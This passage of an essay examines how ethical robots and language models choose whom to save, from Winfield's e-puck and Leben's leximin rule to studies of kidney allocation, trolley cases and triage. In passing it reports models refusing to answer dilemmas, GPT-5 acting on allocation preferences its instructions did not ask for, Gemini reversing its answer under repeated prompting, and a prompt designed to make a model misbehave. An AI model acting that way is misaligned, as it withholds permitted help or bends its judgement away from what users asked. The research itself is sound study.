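In a third trial, the researchers added H2, a second stand-in for a person. H and H2 headed for the hole from the same distance. Winfield (2014) gives the results of 33 runs in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*. Robot A saved one of the two in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

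A had time to save one of the two robots even in the runs where it saved neither. Winfield found the explanation in the videos, which show A starting towards one robot, turning when it detects that the other is also in danger, and reaching neither in time. The software adds a pull towards A's destination to a stronger pull towards any robot in danger, and here the pulls towards the two robots were about equal. It also recalculates every half second without recording which rescue A has begun. The successes came from small chance differences in timing and position. If A happened to detect one robot's danger first, it had often completed that rescue before the other robot's danger could divert it.

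Asimov had imagined this kind of hesitation in *Runaround*. A reader of the blog post replied with Asimov's later remedy, in which the robot chooses at random and sticks to its choice. Winfield had written that the robot "changes its mind", but conceded to another reader that the phrase was too anthropomorphic.

Altogether, A saved 22 of the 66 robots in danger. It would presumably have saved at least 33 if it had picked one at the start of each run and stuck with that choice. Almost any tie-break would have worked, such as a coin toss or a rule of always going to the robot on the left, as long as it was binding. A robot that tossed a new coin every half second would still have turned back and forth.

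Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a tie-break. They thought ethicists rather than engineers should choose it, and Winfield adds that they wanted to test the robot on a balanced dilemma. The omission was reasonable in a laboratory, but it would not be neutral in a real rescue. The robot would sometimes save nobody, which both a utilitarian and someone who favours tossing a coin would reject.

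### A proof and an accidental favourite

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rewrote the rule so that a *model checker* could examine it. A model checker is software that goes through every possible run of a program, whereas an experiment samples only some of them. This required a much simpler world, a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot and two people start along one side, and at each step each person has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

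Dennis and colleagues proved for both people that if the robot detects that a person is in danger and has a safe path to them, that person does not fall in. Yet the second person fell in about 72% of the time, while the first never did.

The cause was the robot's opening move. Its goal lay beyond the hole, so it first drove to the far corner that brought it closest to the goal. From there, the hole lay between it and the second person whenever both people were in danger, so there was no safe path and the proof didn't apply. The rule treats the two people identically, and the difference came from a line of code about reaching the goal quickly. Somebody who watched a hundred runs, though, would probably conclude that the robot valued the first person more. Dennis and colleagues note that choosing at random among equally suitable squares would have changed the result.

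This version ranks outcomes in a strict order, first keeping only the moves that are best for people and then choosing among those the ones that are best for the robot. Dennis and colleagues proved that it never lets a person fall if another move would prevent it. But the strict ranking means that the robot would drive into the hole if every alternative involved bumping into somebody. They acknowledge that their language cannot express the obvious exception, that a robot may come too close to a person in order to avoid its own destruction.

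The e-puck's software used weights to produce the same strict ranking. It added up the weighted considerations for each move and chose the move with the highest total. Its engineers had set the weights so that a bad enough result for a person ruled a move out. Different weights could allow the exception, but carelessly chosen ones could let a large enough benefit elsewhere outweigh a danger to a person.

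### Orders, margins and one line of code

A later version used two NAO robots, which are small humanoids. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, set out to build a consequentialist robot and tested it on Asimov's laws. The robot scores a person's safety from 0 to 1, using the distance *d* in metres at which the person is predicted to end up from a dangerous spot:

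safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

If the score is above 0.75, meaning the person will end up more than about 36 centimetres from the danger, the robot considers its own safety and any order it has received. At 0.75 or lower, it considers only the person's safety. Vanderelst and Winfield say they chose the 10 and the 0.25 arbitrarily and that other values give similar behaviour. That may be true of their four simple tests, but in a less clear-cut case those numbers would determine how near to danger a person has to be before the robot stops obeying orders.

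In the last test, the stand-in for the person ordered the robot to go to one place while walking towards danger in another. The robot disobeyed, blocked the stand-in's path, and then went where it had been told. A robot built like this would probably have ignored Spooner's shout too, because it disregards orders as soon as a person is at serious risk. But the formula includes only one person's safety, so somebody would have to decide how to combine Spooner's and Sarah's scores before the robot could choose between them.

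This version also partly fixes the dithering. The robot acts on the best option only if it beats the next best by at least 0.2, so small fluctuations don't make it switch. If a rescue robot applied the same margin to chances of survival, it would act on the difference between 45% and 11% but not on the difference between 45% and 30%. It could still fail when two people were in equal danger from the start, since neither rescue would beat the other by 0.2 and the robot might continue with what it was doing.

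The rule is a very small part of such a machine. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) reports an experiment with Walter, a robot that used its predictions to help a person in a game. Changing the one line of code that scored the desirability of each action made Walter compete with her instead, and it went for the rewarded button whatever she wanted. The rest of the software predicts what people will do and what will happen to them, which works equally well for helping or competing. This is one reason to keep the rule where others can inspect it. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues propose a separate layer of software for ethical reasoning that checks what the robot is about to do, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*.

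### Leben's rule for the worst-off

The Bristol engineers left the choice between two people to ethicists. The philosopher Derek Leben proposed an answer, mainly for self-driving cars, based on Rawls's idea that fair rules are those people would choose if they did not know who they would be. Rawls thought they would want the worst-off person to do as well as possible. Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, turns this into a procedure called *leximin*. The machine lists everyone's chance of survival under each possible action and takes the action whose lowest chance is highest. If actions tie, it deletes one copy of the tied number from each of their lists and compares the lowest numbers left. If it runs out of numbers, it chooses at random.

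In the river, the result depends on each person's chance if left. The table gives Spooner's chance first and Sarah's second.

| Chances if left | If the robot goes to Spooner | If the robot goes to Sarah | Comparison | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 0% | 45%, 0% | 0%, 11% | 0 and 0 tie, then 45 beats 11 | Spooner |
| 10%, 2% | 45%, 2% | 10%, 11% | 10 beats 2 | Sarah |
| 0.1%, 0% | 45%, 0% | 0.1%, 11% | 0.1 beats 0 | Sarah |
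| 0%, 0.1% | 45%, 0.1% | 0%, 11% | 0.1 beats 0 | Spooner |

The second row is a plausible version of the accident, in which Spooner might struggle free and Sarah almost certainly would not. Trying to rescue Sarah gives 0.21 expected survivors and trying to rescue Spooner gives 0.47, so about 26 more people would die in a hundred such accidents under Leben's rule. With Sarah's chance of surviving unaided at 2%, a machine that maximizes expected survivors would try to rescue her only if Spooner's unaided chance were above 36%. Leben's machine would try to rescue her as soon as his unaided chance was higher than hers, so it resembles a doctor who ranks patients by urgency.

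The last two rows are more worrying, because the choice depends on which of two people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting out alone, and no robot could estimate that from a riverbank. Rounding every chance to the nearest five percentage points would send the robot to Spooner in both rows, but the same problem would then arise between 2% and 3%, since 2% would round to zero and 3% to five.

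The same thing happens in cars. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) gives an example with one passenger and four pedestrians. If the car brakes, it hits the pedestrians, who each have a 5% chance of survival. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 1% chance. In either case, everyone else has a 99% chance. Leben's rule has the car brake, because 5% is better than 1%. On average, 1.19 people then survive, compared with 3.97 if it swerves. The rule has the car swerve only if the 5% and 1% are swapped, even though swerving saves far more people in both versions.

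#### A tie rule that decides whether numbers count

In an earlier paper, Leben had the machine delete every copy of a tied number. In the book, it deletes one copy at a time. This change settles the dispute between Taurek and Parfit about whether to save the greater number.

Suppose a robot can save either two people or one, and anyone it doesn't help is certain to die while anyone it helps is certain to live. The lists of survival chances are (1, 1, 0) for saving the two and (0, 0, 1) for saving the one. The lowest value in both is 0. Under the earlier rule, the machine deletes all the zeros, which leaves only ones in both lists, then deletes those too and tosses a coin. Under the later rule, it deletes a single zero from each list, which leaves (1, 1) and (0, 1), so it saves the two.

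Leben changed the rule because the earlier version could rank two results equally even though one was better for somebody and worse for nobody. For example, it would toss a coin between (1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 2). That seems a good reason for the change. But the number of people still matters only when the odds are exactly tied, which is why the rule favors one passenger over four pedestrians because of a difference of four percentage points. In a standard trolley case, where the odds are tied, Leben's rule sacrifices one person to save five, just as utilitarianism would.

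#### Would people choose this rule?

People who had an equal chance of being Spooner or Sarah would probably reject Leben's rule, for the same reason that the hostages in Bradley's example would reject a coin toss. In the second row of the table, each person would have a 23.5% chance of survival if the robot went to Spooner and a 10.5% chance if it went to Sarah.

Rawls's caution makes more sense for income than for chances of survival, because a person who ends up with the lowest income has to live on it. In the river, the worst outcome is death whichever way the robot goes, and choosing the 23.5% is the best way to avoid it. People also accept very small risks of death for modest benefits every time they cross a road, but Leben's rule forbids any reduction in the worst-off person's chance, however much others would gain.

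Leben could reply that Rawls's choosers know so little about themselves that they cannot assign odds to being any particular person. But Leben assumes, when defending the tie rule, that they have an equal chance of being each of the people who remain, and that assumption would let them calculate the averages.

Another objection is that Leben's rule makes the car brake in the example with the pedestrians, even though the car could calculate in advance that the same rule would almost certainly make it swerve if it had full information. With exact information about who would live and who would die, every number in the car's lists would be 0 or 1. The rule would then choose whichever action saved more people, which in this example would almost always be swerving.

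According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Leben answers that any moral rule will have counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently, and that people who didn't know who they would be might find this result less strange. The first point is true of every rule considered so far, but it doesn't show that this rule's counterintuitive results are acceptable.

Leben also discusses the complaint that such rules penalise people for being careful. If a car has to hit one of two motorcyclists, it will hit the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive. Leben replies, convincingly, that these dilemmas are so rare that nobody would be safer without a helmet. To the charge that the rule is unfair, he replies that if people would choose leximin without knowing who they were, its results are fair by definition. That won't persuade anyone who doubts that people would choose it. The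 complaint about penalising careful people isn't specific to Leben's rule, though, because a machine that counts survivors would often hit the same motorcyclist.

#### Spooner's shout again

Leben's procedure lets people override it by consent, so it could in principle respect Spooner's attempt to give up his claim. Of the book's two standards for consent, the general one becomes stricter the more a person stands to lose, and requires the machine to check for pressure, impairment and ignorance if there is time. If there isn't, the machine follows leximin. At the river, with a life at stake and only seconds to act, the machine would ignore Spooner's shout.

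Leben sets a more permissive standard for robots that care for patients at home. If a patient can state a clear refusal, the robot should respect it, even if she is refusing an amputation that would save her life. By that standard, Spooner's shout might be enough to send the robot to Sarah. Leben doesn't discuss cases in which a person refuses help so that someone else can have it. A programmer would have to pick one of the two standards, and when the person left behind has no chance of survival, that choice would decide who was saved.

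### Planners that spread risk

Most driving decisions involve small changes in risk for several people, not a choice of whom to kill. A car that moves to the left in its lane may make a cyclist safer and an oncoming driver less safe. Leben suggests giving each path a score for the harm it risks, and compares three ways of scoring. If a path carries a risk of 80 for a cyclist and 10 for the car's passenger, a utilitarian car scores it as 90, Leben's car as 80 and a selfish car as 10. He predicts that a utilitarian car would have fewer collisions and that his own might have fewer fatal collisions, and says the best test would be to simulate millions of encounters.

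In one version of Leben's design, the car's destination attracts it and possible harms repel it, much as in the e-puck. Leben accepts that a strong enough attraction could then outweigh the harm, because his theory treats moral obligations as one force among others. Whether a passenger's hurry outweighed a harm would depend on how the engineers had set the weights.

Researchers in Munich have developed a planner for self-driving cars that aims to share risk fairly. According to the Technical University of Munich's *Autonomous driving*, it assesses the varying degrees of risk to pedestrians and motorists instead of treating situations as either/or choices. It is considered the first such software to incorporate the twenty ethics recommendations of a European Commission expert group. Hope's *Ethical Algorithm Developed for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2023) explains that one question behind it is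 whether a car about to crash should put its occupants ahead of everyone else. Leben was one of the examiners of Geisslinger's *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a Munich dissertation on such planning.

Engineers who want to share risk fairly have to define a fair share. They could minimise the total risk, as a utilitarian would, or the difference between people's risks, or the risk to the worst-off person. They could also compromise by minimising a weighted sum of the three, but a simplified planner shows that it is hard to predict from the weights what the machine will do.

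Suppose the planner faces the river case, and anyone it does not rescue is certain to die. Each person's risk is their probability of death, and the planner picks the option with the lowest cost.

| Option | Total risk | Difference | Highest risk | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Spooner | 1.55 | 0.45 | 1 | 3 |
| Go to Sarah | 1.89 | 0.11 | 1 | 3 |
| Save nobody | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

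With equal weights, the planner rates saving Spooner, saving Sarah and letting both drown as equally good. This is because, for any two people, the total risk plus the difference between their risks is exactly twice the higher risk. In a choice between two people, an engineer who gives equal weight to total risk and equality has therefore built a machine that considers only the risk to the worst-off person, though they may have meant to balance two theories. Here the worst-off person is certain to die whatever the machine does, so the options tie, and unlike Leben's rule, this one has no second step for ties. With three or more people, the identity no longer holds, so the same weights could amount to a different theory depending on how many people were in the water.

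If the engineer gives equality slightly more weight than total risk, the planner chooses to save nobody, because two people who are certain to die are equally badly off. This is a case of levelling down. The engineer could prevent it by first removing any option that is worse than another for somebody and better for nobody, which would rule out saving nobody. The robot would then go to Spooner if equality had less weight than total risk, and to Sarah if it had more.

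## Whom do language models save?

Unlike the e-puck, whose rescue rule engineers wrote line by line, a language model has no hand-written rule for whom to save. It learns from large amounts of text and from further training on the answers people prefer, so researchers have to test which people it would save. Most tests have involved donated kidneys, self-driving cars or lifeboats. They usually keep the odds of survival equal or leave them out, so they reveal more about how age, fault and the number of people affect a model's choices than about how it would choose between someone with a 45% chance of survival and someone with an 11% chance.

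### Two patients and one kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on pairs of patients who both needed the only available kidney. In the first experiment, the researchers described each patient by age, number of alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis and number of dependants. Each model judged the same 14 pairs 60 times, and they compared its answers with those of people in an earlier study.

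When the patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models mostly agreed with the majority of people, favouring the younger patient or the lighter drinker. Their choices about dependants were less predictable. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the patient with fewer dependants, whereas most people chose the one with more. When an 18-year-old had no dependants and a 32-year-old had two, GPT-4o chose the 18-year-old every time and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the 32-year-old 97% of the time. Two doctors who both judged by outcomes could disagree in the same way if one counted only the patient's remaining years and the other also counted the people who relied on the patient.

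Each model's answers were also much more uniform than those of the group of people. About 17% of people's answers went against the majority, while 0.2% to 6% of a model's answers went against its usual choice. One person who answered the same question 60 times might be just as uniform. But if many hospitals consulted the same model, its usual choice would become something like a policy, as the NS-4's rule did.

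A second experiment compared eight kinds of patient, who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (no other major problem or skin cancer in remission). The 289 human participants generally put age before drinking, but many models did the reverse. Some models gave one attribute strict priority. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, even if that patient drank heavily and had had cancer and the older one had neither problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. The human participants were more willing to let several disadvantages together outweigh youth.

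DeepSeek's strict priority for the young may reflect a "children first" rule, or it may come from counting life-years. A 30-year-old whose skin cancer is in remission probably has more years to gain from a kidney than a healthy 70-year-old, so either rule might lead to the same choices. To tell them apart, a tester would need a young patient whom the kidney was unlikely to help.

The models' priorities also depended on how the researchers asked. In the main experiments, the models could see their earlier questions and answers. When they saw each question in isolation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking before age to always putting age first. Answers also changed with the temperature setting, which controls randomness. In one pair, the patients differed only by one drink a day. At the default temperature, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and both DeepSeek models always chose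 the lighter drinker, but at both a lower and a higher temperature they always chose the heavier one. A change in randomness could hardly cause this reversal, so something else probably differed between the runs.

Dickerson and colleagues also used pairs of patients from earlier research that had divided people. Most models often chose the patient favoured by the minority. They gave more weight than people did to the expected years of life gained and the hours the patient would work after the transplant, while people gave more weight to obesity and time on the waiting list. This makes the models look more outcome-based than people. But they also often chose against a patient who had committed serious crimes, even if that patient had child dependants or drank less, which looks more like a rule about who deserves help.

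#### Training a model on people's choices

The researchers then trained four smaller models on kidney decisions by 132 people. Each person had judged 40 pairs, and the researchers used 30 for training and kept the other 10 for testing. The training changed the models' choices considerably. For example, they had chosen the lighter drinker much less often than people did, but afterwards they chose the lighter drinker about as often. The best of the four, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 58% of human decisions correctly before training and 77% after. A simple decision tree, which sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, did slightly better at 78%.

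No model could have predicted every decision, because people disagree about the same pair and the model had no information about whose answer it was predicting. Still, 3,960 examples were enough to change whom a model favoured, so a finding about one version of a model may not hold for the next.

### When models choose a lottery

Dickerson and colleagues repeated the first experiment with an option to flip a coin. People used it for most kinds of pair, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, though still much less than people. Most models also rarely took a third option when it read "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". After training on human decisions that included coin flips, the four smaller models began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they missed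 more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, three of the same researchers, later found almost the opposite in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026). They tested 12 models, mostly newer ones, and ran seven of them both with and without extended reasoning before the answer. The models could give a kidney to a patient with no history of unhealthy behaviour, give it to one who had smoked, drunk heavily or taken drugs but had since stopped, or choose between the two at random.

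In an earlier study, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the patient with the healthier past, and about 29% preferred a random choice. Most of the models opted for a random choice nearly every time. They gave the kidney to the patient with the healthier past in 9.4% of answers with extended reasoning and 24.7% without it. Llama 4 Scout, by contrast, chose that patient almost every time and never opted for a random choice. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to people's answers, but it gave the kidney to the former smoker, drinker or drug user about 20% of the time, compared with 3.2% for people.

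Hosseini and colleagues attribute the change to their scenario, in which the two patients were otherwise identical and their past behaviour had equal medical effects. In the earlier study, a model could have favoured the lighter drinker because the kidney seemed likely to benefit that patient more. The wording of the option doesn't explain the change, because the models still preferred a lottery when the researchers called it "flip a coin".

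If this explanation is right, both results fit a model that gives the kidney to whoever would benefit more and holds a lottery when the benefits are equal. A robot that chose this way would go to Spooner, since 45% is far higher than 11%. But the two studies also tested mostly different models, so changes in training may explain part of the difference.

Hosseini and colleagues' hip-replacement scenario offers some further evidence. Smoking had contributed to the illness in the kidney and lung cancer scenarios. In the hip scenario, it had not caused the illness but could complicate recovery from surgery, so the models had reason to expect a worse result for the smoker. On average, the models chose the non-smoker in 23% of hip cases, 16% of kidney cases and 12% of lung cases. Claude Haiku without extended reasoning changed most, from always choosing the lottery in the kidney and lung cases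 to choosing the non-smoker in 85% of hip cases. Most models changed little, though, and the overall difference could be due to chance. A harder recovery is also a much smaller disadvantage than a lower chance of survival.

Fault seems to affect these models' choices less than it affected the judgments of the people who wanted Sundvall and colleagues' robot lifeguard to save the innocent fisherman. Most of these models did not hold smoking against a person, and a robot that treated drinking the same way would not hold it against the motorboaters.

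#### Breaking ties without a lottery

A model that has no lottery option must break a tie some other way. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) had GPT-5 choose between two patients 30,618 times in October 2025. The chosen patient would receive a service such as a faster specialist appointment or a place in a home monitoring programme, not life-saving treatment. The instructions stated that both patients had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit. The patients differed in age, gender, race, appearance, job, public profile, donations to the hospital and connections to its leaders.

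By the researchers' estimates, GPT-5 would choose an Indigenous patient over an otherwise similar white patient 80.7% of the time, and a Black patient over a white one 66.3% of the time. It would choose someone in a high-status job over an hourly worker only 30.5% of the time, and a major donor over a non-donor 32% of the time. Whether a patient was 30 or 60 made no significant difference. GPT-5 also chose the patient presented first in 76.6% of comparisons, but the estimates correct for this.

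An outcome-based machine would have no reason to prefer either patient, because the benefits were equal, and neither would a machine that gave everyone an equal claim. Someone might defend giving extra priority to groups that have had worse care in the past, but the instructions did not ask for this, and a hospital using the model might not notice the preference. In the river case, such preferences would have less influence on a machine that follows the odds, but they could decide whom it rescues when two people's chances are equal.

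### Self-driving cars

Researchers have also given language models dilemmas from the Moral Machine survey. In preliminary tests described in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), models often refused to answer. Testers can reduce refusals by insisting on a choice. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), for example, models must decide whom a car with failed brakes should save and give only "A" or "B" as their final decision. Neither this prompt nor the original survey offers a lottery as an option.

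Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, followed up earlier work in which larger models had agreed more closely with people. The study covered 75 model versions, including GPT, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek models. Most judged 10,000 scenarios that varied nine features, including the number of people in danger and whether they were young or old. For each feature, Takemoto calculated how much it changed the probability that the model would spare someone. Takemoto then measured how much each model differed from people by the overall distance between its nine effects and the human averages.

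Larger models were closer to people, but the distance fell by only about 21% with each tenfold increase in size, so halving it would take a model about a thousand times as large. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer to people, especially among smaller models.

The overall distance between a model's choices and people's doesn't show how much age or numbers affect the model's choices. Suppose people spare the young 50 percentage points more often than the old, and larger groups 50 points more often than smaller ones. A model with gaps of 90 points for age and 50 for numbers is as far from people as one with gaps of 50 and 10, but the first nearly always spares the young, while group size barely affects the second's choices. Even a distance of zero would not identify a moral theory, because the human average combines the answers of people who hold different theories.

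Individual answers can be surprising on both points. In *A Comparative Analysis of Ethical and Safety Gaps in LLMs* (2025), DeepSeek often saved one scientist instead of two people it knew nothing about. This could still be an outcome-based choice if the model expected the scientist to help many others and assumed that neither of the other two would do as much. When Gemini had to give the last seat in an escape rocket to a child or an elderly person, it first favoured the child, who had more life ahead, but switched to the elderly person after repeated prompting and then went back and forth. A rescue robot that reconsidered whenever a bystander challenged it could dither as the e-puck did.

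### Trolleys and lifeboats

In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) gave models from eight companies two trolley cases and a lifeboat case. In the standard trolley case, the model could throw a lever to divert the trolley. In the other, it could stop the trolley only by pushing someone off a footbridge. In the lifeboat case, only eight of nine people could be saved, and the model had to decide whom to leave behind.

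| Model | Throw the lever? | Push the person? | Left behind by the lifeboat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | No | Elderly grandmother |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | No | Artist |
| Perplexity's Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | Yes | No | Artist |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | No | Able-bodied sailor |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | Yes | Artist |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | Declined | Declined | Elderly grandmother |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Yes | No | Artist |
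| Grok 4 | Yes | No | Elderly grandmother |

Six models chose to pull a lever to divert the trolley but refused to push someone into its path, although the same numbers of lives were at stake, so they were not simply counting survivors. Only Gemini chose to save more people in both cases. This doesn't tell us much about the river case, where a rescue doesn't require harming anyone.

The lifeboat case is closer to a rescue dilemma, but eight of the nine people get a place whoever stays behind. The choice therefore affects the number of survivors only if some passengers can help the others stay alive. Most models left behind the artist or the grandmother. Claude and Gemini also offered to give up their own places, which makes sense only if the model imagines itself as one of the nine.

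Every model picked someone, although a lottery would be an obvious solution if all nine had equal claims. Neuman and colleagues recommend that future tests explicitly offer random selection. They would also swap the passengers' demographic labels and separate a person's usefulness in the boat from their later contribution to society. This would help show whether a model left the grandmother behind because she couldn't row or because she was old. They also advise repeating each question in fresh conversations, so readers should not treat the table as a fixed profile of each model.

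A model's answer can also change when it talks to other copies of itself. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), six models rated sacrificial dilemmas alone and then in groups of two or three copies. After discussion, all six rated directly harming one person to help several as more acceptable, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Their ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, such as by flipping a switch. A company that tested one robot alone might therefore misjudge what several would do together, at least if the rescue required harming someone.

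### Agreement with people about science fiction

*SciFi-Benchmark* covers a much wider range of decisions. Its questions come from a language model, which first listed 824 works, including films, series, novels and some non-fiction, in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision. The model then described each important decision from memory and made up other things the machine could have done. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers. Some descriptions are inaccurate. In one, the computer Skynet from *The Terminator* plans its nuclear attack to preserve life on Earth, whereas in the film it sees people as a threat to itself.

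People labelled 264 answers to 51 of the questions as acceptable or not. The fictional machines' decisions matched people's votes 21.2% of the time. Google's Gemini matched them 79.4% of the time, and 95.8% when its prompt included a "constitution", a list of rules that a model had derived from other stories. With a prompt meant to make the model misbehave, adding the constitution raised agreement from 23.3% to 92.3%.

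The gap between fictional and real machines is less impressive than it looks, partly because stories often depend on machines making bad decisions. The scores also measure slightly different things. The fictional machine is scored only on the one thing it did, while the language model is scored on its judgements of every answer on the list. It may be easier to recognise that a nuclear attack is unacceptable than to find a good alternative.

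All these percentages measure how closely a model agrees with people, not which moral theory it applies. For example, one question is whether HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, should let an astronaut back in after it has killed his colleague. A utilitarian and a deontologist would both say yes. Following a written constitution doesn't make the model a deontologist either.

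The benchmark is also poorly suited to cases like the river rescue. An answer counts towards the score only if the people who label it agree, and the NS-4's choice divides viewers. Even if the rescue is among the 9,056 questions, it might not produce a usable label. If it did, a high score would show only that the model agreed with the voters about Spooner and Sarah. The makers also tested their constitutions on the ASIMOV Benchmark, which uses real images and hospital injury reports, and found them among the best performers. This suggests that the constitutions are useful outside fiction, but that test also measures agreement with people.

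### Triage and survival odds

Tests of medical triage come closer to showing how models treat unequal chances of survival. In *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark*, Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald (2025) gave six older models 87 descriptions of casualties from training materials for emergency workers. The models had to sort each person into one of four groups: minor injuries, injuries that can wait, injuries that need immediate treatment, and people who are dead or unlikely to survive. Patients in the last group receive comfort, while most resources go to people with better chances. Triage therefore includes a rule about chances of survival, but the models judged one person at a time instead of choosing between people.

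All the models except Mistral did better than guessing. When the commercial models made mistakes, they usually assigned too much care. In a disaster, this can mean sending a rescuer to someone who will probably die while a person with better odds waits. The open models more often assigned too little care.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mixtral were less accurate when told to reason as utilitarians, even though triage aims to save as many people as possible. Several models also did worse when told to reason as deontologists. So a model that can describe a moral theory may still apply it badly, and telling a rescue robot to be utilitarian might not save more people.

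More recent tests mostly measure how well models recognise urgency. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 gave exactly the expected level of urgency in 77.3% of its answers about breathing problems, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70.7% and Grok 4.1 in 63.3%. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT underestimated the urgency in 8% of its answers, Gemini in 16% and Grok in 22%. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models with doctors and found that none agreed with them closely enough to work alone. Urgency mainly concerns a person's chance of surviving without help, so a model could score perfectly on these tests and still misjudge whom it could help most in the river.

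Some researchers have asked models to choose between patients or between rules. In *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Advanced made triage decisions about pairs of simulated patients. Their scores depended on agreement with an expert clinician's preferences, and small changes to those preferences considerably changed which model scored highest. *Simulating Ethics* (2025) describes rules for sharing ventilators that panels of language models could debate. One rule gives ventilators to the patients most likely to survive in the short term. Another also ranks patients by prognosis but breaks ties with a lottery that gives an extra ticket to people from the most deprived areas and to front-line health workers. Debating such rules can show which policy a model supports, but doesn't require the model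 to choose between two particular people.

Few studies seem to have given a model two people's different chances of survival and asked it whom to save. The kidney studies suggest that many models would take the odds into account, since many gave considerable weight to expected years gained and often chose a lottery when the benefits were equal. But those studies don't show whether a model would save an adult with a 45% chance of survival over a child with an 11% chance, or how high the child's chance would have to be before the model chose the child.

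## Do a language model's reasons show which theory it applies?

If a choice fits several theories, researchers can ask the language model for its reasons. Models readily give them, and this stated reasoning, written before or after the choice, often sounds like a moral theory. "More people will live" sounds utilitarian, while "every life has equal worth" sounds like duty-based ethics. Researchers have sorted such reasons by theory and checked how stable they are. More recently, they have edited the reasons to see whether the choice changes.

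### Sixteen kinds of reason

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway and colleagues gave 85 models 640 versions of a dilemma about a car with failed brakes. Each of the two groups in danger had one to five people, and the groups could differ in size, age, gender, social status or fitness. In one format, the model reasoned step by step before choosing, and in the other it explained its choice afterwards.

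Samway and colleagues read about 100 answers and found sixteen kinds of reason. They classed eight as consequentialist, such as saving the most lives, and eight as deontological, such as treating everyone as equals or choosing at random. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the reasons in every answer. To check Gemini's labels, one graduate student labelled 64 answers and a second labelled eight of them. Gemini's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when labels are wrong or missing, was 0.82. That is fairly good, but it depends almost entirely on one person's labels. It also measures only whether Gemini picked the right reasons from the list, not whether the researchers classed each reason under the right theory.

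The table shows the share of outcome-based reasons minus the share of duty-based ones, averaged across models, in percentage points.

| Groups differ in | Reasons before the choice | Reasons after the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Age | +36 | +58 |
| Gender | −14 | 0 |
| Social status | −4 | +10 |
| Fitness | +3 | +24 |
| All dilemmas | +5 | +23 |

On these averages, reasoning before the choice was close to evenly split, with about 53% outcome-based reasons and 47% duty-based ones, although according to the paper's abstract it tends to favour duties. Explanations after the choice were about 62% outcome-based. The order clearly made a difference, but the models as a whole don't look deontological in either format.

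When the models reasoned before choosing, they gave fewer outcome-based reasons than when they chose first, but they saved the larger group more often. On a scale from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger), they scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they chose first. Samway and colleagues compared four models before and after developers trained them on which of two answers people preferred. After this training, the three largest models gave more duty-based reasons, yet all four saved the larger group more often. Someone who read only the reasons would have thought that those three now gave less weight to the number of people saved.

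Samway and colleagues suspect that when a model chooses before giving reasons, it relies on associations from its training and then constructs an outcome-based justification. In support, they found that reasons given before the choice predicted how often a model saved the larger group better than reasons given afterward did. As the researchers say, this doesn't show that the earlier reasons caused the choices.

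### Which theory does a reason belong to?

Some of the mismatch between models' reasons and their choices probably comes from how the reasons were sorted into moral theories. Models that cited equality more often also saved the larger group more often, which is puzzling only if equality is a purely deontological reason. Parfit thought that more people count for more because each person counts equally.

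"Save the vulnerable" is also on the deontological list. But someone who judges acts only by their outcomes can give the same reason if they think a benefit does more good when it goes to a person who is worse off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Suppose a model wrote that the man in the river might get out by himself and the girl could not. The judge might label this "save the vulnerable", a duty, or "max hope", the consequentialist reason of helping the weaker person so that everyone has a better chance of surviving. The model might only have been comparing how much a rescue would raise each person's chance of survival.

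The list has the opposite problem when it treats past contributions to society as a consequentialist reason. A rescue can't change what somebody has already done, so favouring people for their past contributions looks more like a judgement about what they deserve. Among the reasons given before the choice, the two theories were so closely balanced that moving 3% of the reasons from the consequentialist list to the deontological one would reverse which theory was ahead. Samway and colleagues accept that some of their reasons could fit either theory, depending on the context.

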